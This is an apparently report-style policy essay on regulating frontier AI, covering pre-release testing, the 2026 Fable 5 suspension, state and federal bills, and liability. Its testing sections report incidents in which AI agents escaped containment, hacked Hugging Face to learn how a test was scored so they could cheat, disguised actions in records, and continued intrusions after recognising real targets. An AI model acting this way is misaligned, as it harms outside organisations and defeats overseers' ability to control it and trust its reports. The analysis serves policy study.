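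Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

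Developers would bear some cost, although the largest have already promised to do many of these things. Companies may also fear that the reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Since then, California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, also calls on governments to set up reporting by frontier developers to produce evidence.

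Rinehart would reply that American officials already have plenty of tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. This is a good answer for harms such as fraud or unfair refusals of credit, because victims complain, courts collect the facts, and a legislature that waits two years will know much more than it does now.

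Waiting is less informative when a danger can stay hidden. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would cause visible trouble in half of all years, one quiet year lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would cause visible trouble in only one year in fifty, a quiet year lowers the chance only to 9.8%, so legislators learn almost nothing. Opponents of SB 1047 were right that nobody had observed a mass-casualty event, but they should have expected the same if the models were dangerous but not yet capable enough to cause one, or if nobody had yet misused them.

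Rinehart and Casper's group agree more on this point than they seem to. Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, and he wants the federal government to handle speculative risks instead of the states. A federal duty to report dangerous test results would help with detection, and it is also one of the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. Legislators could pass it now and decide later whether to ban anything.

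If the reports remain inconclusive, Rinehart sees little danger in letting sales continue, because he assumes that officials will be able to respond once they understand what needs regulating. Casper and colleagues disagree because they think the first clear evidence could be a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Who is right depends on the system. If the owner can switch it off and its harms build up slowly, legislators can wait and learn from its use. But if one copy could cause an irreversible catastrophe, useful evidence has to come from tests before release.

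## Whether testing before release escapes the dilemma

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it to users. In principle it removes the information problem, because testers learn about a danger while the system is still easy to change and nobody depends on it. In the earlier invented example, a change that cost 5 in the first year was not worthwhile because the chance of harm seemed to be only 2%. If a test before launch raised that estimate to 30%, the same change would prevent an expected harm of 30, six times its cost.

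### How approval works for medicines and aircraft

American regulators have required tests like this for decades. A drug company studies the dose and toxicity of a compound, tries it on thousands of patients in several phases, and sends the results to the FDA, whose reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide. An aircraft maker agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on ground and flight tests, and can sell the design only after the FAA accepts the results. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes similar rules for frontier models, counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year.

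In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. An American company had begun selling the medicine, a liquid for throat infections, in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze.

Drug approval still fails sometimes. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials can also be too small to detect rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case, but the drug will harm about 100 of the first million people who take it.

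The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software to push the nose down. Boeing had made this software more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds, although most airline pilots had never heard of the software. *Certified Safe* does not include these deaths in its count of two, because both aircraft crashed outside the United States.

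### Five conditions for an informative test

A tester examines a product in a laboratory, on a particular day, and wants to know what it will do later in the hands of millions of people. The test gives society early control only if five things are true:

1. The testers know what to look for.
2. The test conditions resemble use.
3. The product stays the same afterwards.
4. The test itself does no serious harm.
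5. Someone can refuse approval.

The company that sold the 1937 medicine did not test it for toxicity, the first trials of Vioxx were shorter than many patients' use of it, and Boeing changed its software after the initial safety assessment. Passing a test with a fault like these is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a pass lowers that chance to about 1% when the test misses one dangerous system in ten, but only to about 9% when it misses nine in ten. A 90% miss rate is also well above the 40% at which testing stopped being better than immediate release in the earlier worked example.

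A weak test can still be valuable when it finds something, because a danger that testers have seen is real whatever else they missed.

### What testers look for and how long they have

Outside testers mostly examine abilities whose misuse is easy to imagine. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR lets a model attempt each task six times and checks for cheating before it estimates the model's time horizon. In theory the runs take about a day, but repairs and human checks usually extend the process to at least one to two weeks. METR also lacks the capacity to test everything, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

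METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because it has too few hard tasks. A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and estimating it requires many tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a skilled person eight hours or more, and, according to METR (2026) in March, none would take more than 30. Equally reasonable ways of fitting the curve would have lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Even before the warning, according to a note from METR (2026), it was unclear whether one Claude model's true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR can therefore still set a lower limit on a model's capability, but for the strongest models it can no longer set the upper limit that officials would need to decide whether a model is too dangerous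 to release.

Government testers may get more time than METR usually needs, but far less than drug reviewers get. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. One reason for haste is that newer models could be far more capable by the end of a ten-month review.

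The order concentrates on hacking and calls for a "classified benchmarking process", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the government's testing centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance. About 30 frontier models got roughly half of the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have harmful uses. This is a useful warning about safeguards, but a correct answer does not show that a novice could carry out the chemistry.

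AI agents carry out tasks in many steps on their own. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, says that older tests of agents checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and so missed mistakes along the way.

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a copy of an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'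 hacking powers* (2026). It had still not made the scheme public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without any published results, outside researchers cannot tell whether the testers are looking for the right dangers, though publishing every detail of a hacking test could help attackers.

### Laboratory conditions and later changes

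Developers often test a model without the safeguards they give the public version, to learn what the model itself can do. After the incidents of July 2026, described below, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer infrastructure during a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public. A test without safeguards can therefore greatly overstate the danger of a hosted model. It is a better guide to the danger of a stolen copy or a model with published weights, whose users can remove the safeguards. Regulators need both kinds of test and need to know which one a developer has run. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

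Testing before release also covers far fewer conversations than a successful product handles. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, whereas a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily. Running more test conversations improves the odds, but it would not reveal a harm that exists only when a large part of society uses the product, such as the pressure on teenagers to join the social network their friends use.

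People keep changing AI models after testing, whereas a pill's composition stays the same after its trial. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations points out that extra training on a few examples can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Tools and supporting software can also give a model dangerous abilities that testers did not find in the original. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, without changing the model.

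A regulator could require the owner of a hosted model to repeat the tests after each important update. *Certified Safe* proposes adding duties that continue after release, like those the FDA imposes for medicines and the FAA for aircraft. Neither arrangement works well for published weights, because no one can inspect every altered copy. Testers can at least try the most likely alterations before the developer publishes the weights.

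### Tests that reached real systems

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training new models for research. It had cut many of its agents off from the internet and from one another, but some got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service that supplied software. One team noticed some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests, in which agents try to break into software.

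The agents soon found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

After six days of investigation at OpenAI, three outside researchers reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.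 Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the test.

The tasks that no model had solved caused most of the trouble, but METR's difficulty shows that testers need harder tasks to measure the strongest models. Testers can reduce this problem by checking that each task has a solution and by letting an agent stop without penalty.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, the test machines had internet access, although the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without it. One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, another convinced itself again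 that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Those six were about one in every 23,500 runs. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests therefore needs containment that almost never fails. Anthropic concluded that test sites increasingly need the same security as any other system where its models run.

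Both companies eventually stopped the tests, and the known damage was limited. OpenAI's early warnings reached staff who could have acted, but those staff did not recognise how serious the problem was. The second of the four steps therefore failed inside the company, where officials could not see it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Robert Kehoe used to defend leaded petrol.

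OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors after studying what had happened.

The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they checked, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. A regulator who judged a model by its test records could therefore be relying on altered records.

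These incidents weaken the idea that testing always comes before exposure. An agent that can act over a network may reach outsiders as soon as testing begins. If one copy could do irreversible harm, a badly contained test would be as dangerous as a trial release to a few users.

### Who can refuse approval

In the United States, no one has a general power to refuse approval for a frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the June order is expressly not intended to create compulsory licences. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the need for approval gives drug companies a strong reason to obey the law, whereas large technology companies budget for fines.

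Even so, the government in effect held back a model in 2026. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how officials applied export controls to Anthropic's strongest models after the company widened access to them. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce the rule without shutting the models down, and its Fable model was unavailable for weeks.

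Londoño calls this licensing in disguise, and thinks it may be worse than an open system because nobody published a standard or allowed an appeal. He also expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse its voluntary tests. His example gives that prediction little support, since Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that the model was safe. The episode is better evidence for his complaint about unpredictable decisions.

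### Approval, earlier control or resilience

*Certified Safe* would make the power to refuse explicit. A developer would need permission before training a model with more computing power than a set threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements the model must meet and the experiments that would show it met them. The regulator would allow release only if the model passed. *Certified Safe* argues that this is practical because few companies can afford to train frontier models and they all follow similar steps.

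It also says that researchers do not yet have reliable experiments for every requirement, and calls for urgent work on them. The FDA's history suggests that a regulator can start before its tests are perfect. Until 1962 the FDA worked under the 60-day limit that Frances Kelsey faced, and could not require proof that a drug worked. But Congress passed the laws of 1938 and 1962 only after drug disasters, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pass a better law.

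Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied how far FDA-style approval could be adapted to AI, including in work with Carson Ezell. He has also proposed a way to prepare for harms that no test has revealed. The American government requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in August 2026 Carpenter argued that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Carpenter*. Officials would then have a cost estimate before any disaster, although it would depend on which disasters they had imagined.

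The Centre for Future Generations thinks control at release comes too late, because a dangerous model can escape or be stolen while it is still inside the company. It wants governments to decide which kinds of system are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development starts. The July incidents support its concern, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. But officials know less the earlier they intervene, so a ban on development brings back the information problem. *Certified Safe* recommends considering tests at intervals during training, which is a sensible compromise. These tests give officials some evidence before the model is finished, though officials could not rely on them unless the developer contained them as well.

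Other critics of approval would put more effort into monitoring released systems and into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Rinehart, who defends waiting before regulating, puts detection ahead of prevention for existential risks. Londoño fears that companies would capture an approval agency or that politicians would use it against their opponents. He wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

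Monitoring can reveal harms that appear only with wide use, and better computer security protects people whichever model an attacker uses, including foreign or published models that no American agency approved. But monitoring works poorly on copies running on private computers, and resilience does little against a disaster from which nobody could recover.

Testing, monitoring and resilience are therefore useful against different harms.

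| Possible harm | Whether testing before release can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Usually, if the tasks are hard enough |
| Giving expert help with weapons | Partly, because tests show what the model knows better than what a novice could do with it |
| A failure in one conversation in a million | Only with very large numbers of test conversations |
| Abilities that users add later | Partly, if testers try the likely additions first |
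| Effects on friendships, schools or jobs | No, because they arise from mass use |
| Behaviour that appears only outside tests | Not reliably |

Testing is most useful against dangerous abilities that a single copy of a model could use, which officials cannot safely wait to see in public. Harms from mass use usually build up over time, so monitoring can often reveal them while the owner of a hosted model can still change it. The hardest case is a model that passes its tests but later behaves dangerously and needs only one opportunity to do irreversible harm, because monitoring might reveal the danger too late. Researchers would need some other kind of evidence, perhaps from examining how the model processes information internally, which the Centre for Future Generations suggests as a supplement to testing.

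## What regulators and courts can order about frontier AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government issued an order after learning of a weakness in the model, and Anthropic switched it off for all users within hours. This is the best evidence so far that officials can stop a frontier model.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic built Fable 5 on a more powerful model, Mythos 5, and added safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around those safeguards, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department therefore used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone.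 Most of this account comes from Anthropic, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed that the jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, worked in only one specific instance, and that the same trick would get similar abilities out of other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with such a flaw, no frontier developer could release anything. But it also said that a statute should let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

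In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that a cautious official stops the transfer first and settles the technical merits later. The consequences support this view, at least for a single order. A false alarm deprived customers of two models for less than three weeks, while a missed warning might have led to attacks that nobody could undo. Anthropic's objection becomes stronger if such orders are frequent, because a developer cannot prepare for an unpublished standard.

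The order may not have been simply a response to danger. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution about national security. If it was an attack, it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they liked.

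On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases, and tell them about malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. For a few weeks the United States had something close to an approval system, although the president had signed an order on 2 June that ruled out compulsory licences.

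The suspension has limits as a precedent. Anthropic says officials helped test the model before its release, so either the tests missed the weakness or the testers thought it unimportant. The public then had the model for three days, which is a short delay for a harm that builds up over many uses but long enough for one person to start an irreversible attack. Switching the models off worked only because Anthropic hosted them and had not published their weights.

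The order also relied on export control law, which was written for another purpose. It barred only foreigners, and the shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Otherwise, Anthropic could have kept both models running for Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak. Export controls are also a poor fit for a danger inside the company, such as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July, because American staff could keep running the model.

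### Which authorities can stop a release

The rules that normally apply to frontier models give officials much less power than they used in June. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | What developers do | Whether an authority can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntarily give officials access for up to 30 days before release | No |
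| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntarily adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Similar duties, with safety audits | No |
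| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models, and report serious incidents | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, and can fine its developer |
| US export controls | Obtain a licence if the Commerce Department requires one | In effect yes, as in June |

*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, explains the first row. National security agencies decide which models are powerful enough to examine, and the developer decides whether to take part and when to release. WilmerHale expects some of these voluntary terms to appear in government contracts, which would give companies that sell to the government a reason to accept them.

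Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. These measures could help a company notice its own mistakes. But the auditor reports to the board, so if the directors decide to release a model despite a bad audit, no official has the right to overrule them. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

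California passed SB 53 in September 2025 to get more evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design and publish their own safety practices, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The law is a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma but a weak deterrent, because its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's recent $965 billion valuation.

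Only the EU has both a standing power to remove a frontier model from the market and fines large enough to matter. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But no European authority has to approve such a model before its release, so the EU would usually learn of a danger after its citizens had started using the model.

### How long the EU took

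Two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act bear on how fast a legislature can move. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The other covers general-purpose models, which the Commission's April 2021 proposal did not regulate as such. The European Parliament proposed duties for these models in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Lag | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
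|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ended with the proposal of April 2021; no agreed start | November 2022 to June 2023: 7 months |
| Decision | April 2021 to June 2024: 38 months | June 2023 to June 2024: 12 months |
| Implementation | June 2024 to December 2027: 42 months | June 2024 to August 2026, when the power to fine began: 26 months |
| Effect | Too early to measure | Too early to measure |

The main duties for high-risk systems will take effect 80 months after the proposal, which is about a year less than the average American workplace safety standard took. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

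The rules for general-purpose models took 45 months from ChatGPT's release to the first possible fine. They would have taken longer if Parliament had not been able to add them to a bill that was already two years old. A legislature starting from nothing in 2023 would first have had to draft definitions, create an enforcement office and set the scale of fines. This supports the advice to prepare early, even if a different danger arrives.

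Forty-five months is still a long time compared with the pace of the technology. Companies released several generations of frontier models in that time, and the models the Commission can now withdraw are far more capable than the ones that alarmed Parliament.

### Powers that Congress may add or remove

No federal statute yet gives an American official the explicit power to block a dangerous model, but several bills would. The furthest developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would fill two of the gaps in the June suspension by covering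 American users and models still inside the company.

A commerce secretary might struggle to show a court that a catastrophe was "imminent" if the model had behaved well so far. OSHA likewise left its own emergency power unused for decades because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. The requirement is more useful than the power to order a shutdown, since it would make every other power easier to use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause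 and superintelligence ban* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that no vote was scheduled on any of three Senate bills. In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses from January, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump opposes compulsory licensing, so a blocking power will probably become law only with his consent or after a disaster.

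Congress could also take powers away, as it did from the CFTC in 2000. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of California's law. Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive, but Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. A Senate draft in September likewise combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

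Overriding state AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block releases could be a good bargain for reducing the risk of catastrophe, because no state can block a release today. A law that overrode the states without creating that power would be a bad outcome, and some proposals come close to it. One House draft would freeze state AI laws for three years. In a debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responded that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold during such a freeze. Technology companies argue for one national rule on the grounds that conflicting state laws are expensive to obey, especially for small firms. But the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train extremely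 large models, and few of those are small.

Even without a statute, the White House has already discouraged some states from regulating AI. Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI each sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So the courts have not yet settled whether the federal government can set aside state AI laws without an act of Congress.

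### How late officials hear of incidents

An authority that can block an AI system still has to learn of a problem before it can act. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government, and the government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. By contrast, American officials learned of the weakness in Fable 5, assessed it and sent an order within three days of its release.

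Other incidents of 2026 also came to light slowly. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing between May and August. The press reported this only in the autumn. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents as the attackers. Anthropic's models made intrusions as early as April, but the company found them only when it searched its records in July.

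Disclosure in these cases may be delayed because a company doesn't know what its agents have done, which calls for better monitoring, or because it knows and doesn't tell anyone, which a legal deadline can fix. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An EU code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But these periods start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the three months when Anthropic didn't know.

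California's definition is also narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads a foreign government's files without hurting anyone may fall outside it, and any report would go to California's emergency office, not to the Australian government. Singer and colleagues say the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

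The federal government may go further. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a Super Intelligence Force that Trump created on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, and he says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if nobody told it to. His recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, and a new bipartisan group of House members plans to investigate failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

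### Pauses that companies chose

Companies, not authorities, paused frontier model training in August and September. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

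These pauses are evidence that developers, rather than regulators, will stop dangerous AI in time. The developers knew about the danger first, could act within hours, and gave up some progress in a competitive market. But they also decided when to stop, how much to stop and when the danger had passed. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outside body had to agree.

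Competition limits how long one company will pause alone, so several leaders of AI companies have called for the industry to slow down together. American law makes that risky. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement among developers to "pace" AI, and Crowell & Moring notes that the Accord may raise similar concerns because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. A court that treated a joint safety pause as a cartel would hinder efforts to slow AI, the opposite of what optimists expect courts to do.

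### What lawsuits can achieve

Lawyers have moved faster against chatbots than they did against social media. On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after Meta's settlement with the states, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, making many claims similar to those against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints in the same week. These suits came less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The first jury verdict over social media addiction came almost 20 years after Facebook opened to teenagers, though filing a suit is much easier than winning one.

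The private suits mostly concern deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and other families have sued over a murder in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case and blames misuse of its product. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued in California, where OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. If the families win that point, developers would have a strong reason to report such threats to the police, which could bring some warnings to officials sooner.

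The suits can also bring compensation, release internal documents and lead to safer designs, as the social media cases did, but they come late for any particular model. The parents of Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy who died in February, sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT helped her to stop taking her medicine. OpenAI had withdrawn the model from the consumer version of ChatGPT the day after she is thought to have died, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). A judgment could therefore change only how OpenAI builds later models.

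Damages work less well as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $965 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $50 trillion (the odds and losses are invented). The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is less than $1 billion. Shareholders would therefore lose money on a safety measure that removed the risk for $5 billion a year, even though it would cost only a tenth of the expected harm.

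In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would also require developers to carry insurance. If an AI system caused a limited accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, since nobody could collect damages after the disaster itself.

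Suppose that limited accidents in the example are 100 times as common as the disaster, or about one every ten years, and that each does $10 million of harm. To make the company bear the missing $49 billion a year, a court would have to add about $490 billion to the award for each accident. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which suggests a limit of about $90 million here. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Weil accepts that courts would have to change some of their rules, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

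The size of the award would also depend on the estimated chance of a disaster that has never happened. If accidents were just as common, a jury that put that chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would award a tenth as much, and informed forecasters' estimates differ by far more than tenfold. The method also requires a limited accident to happen first, so if a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case to hear. Weil's idea is still better than ordinary liability at making developers care about near misses, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses will happen.

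Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A private body could pay engineers more than the government does and rewrite its tests in weeks. But the legal protection would remove part of the threat that makes companies careful, and developers could seek out the most lenient certifier, as American banks did with regulators before 2008.

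FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a stricter model for such a body. It is a private organisation that American brokers fund, and federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, while the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. An AI version could order a developer to delay a release without waiting for Congress to define every danger. Public supervision would also give joint safety standards better protection from antitrust suits than a private agreement has.

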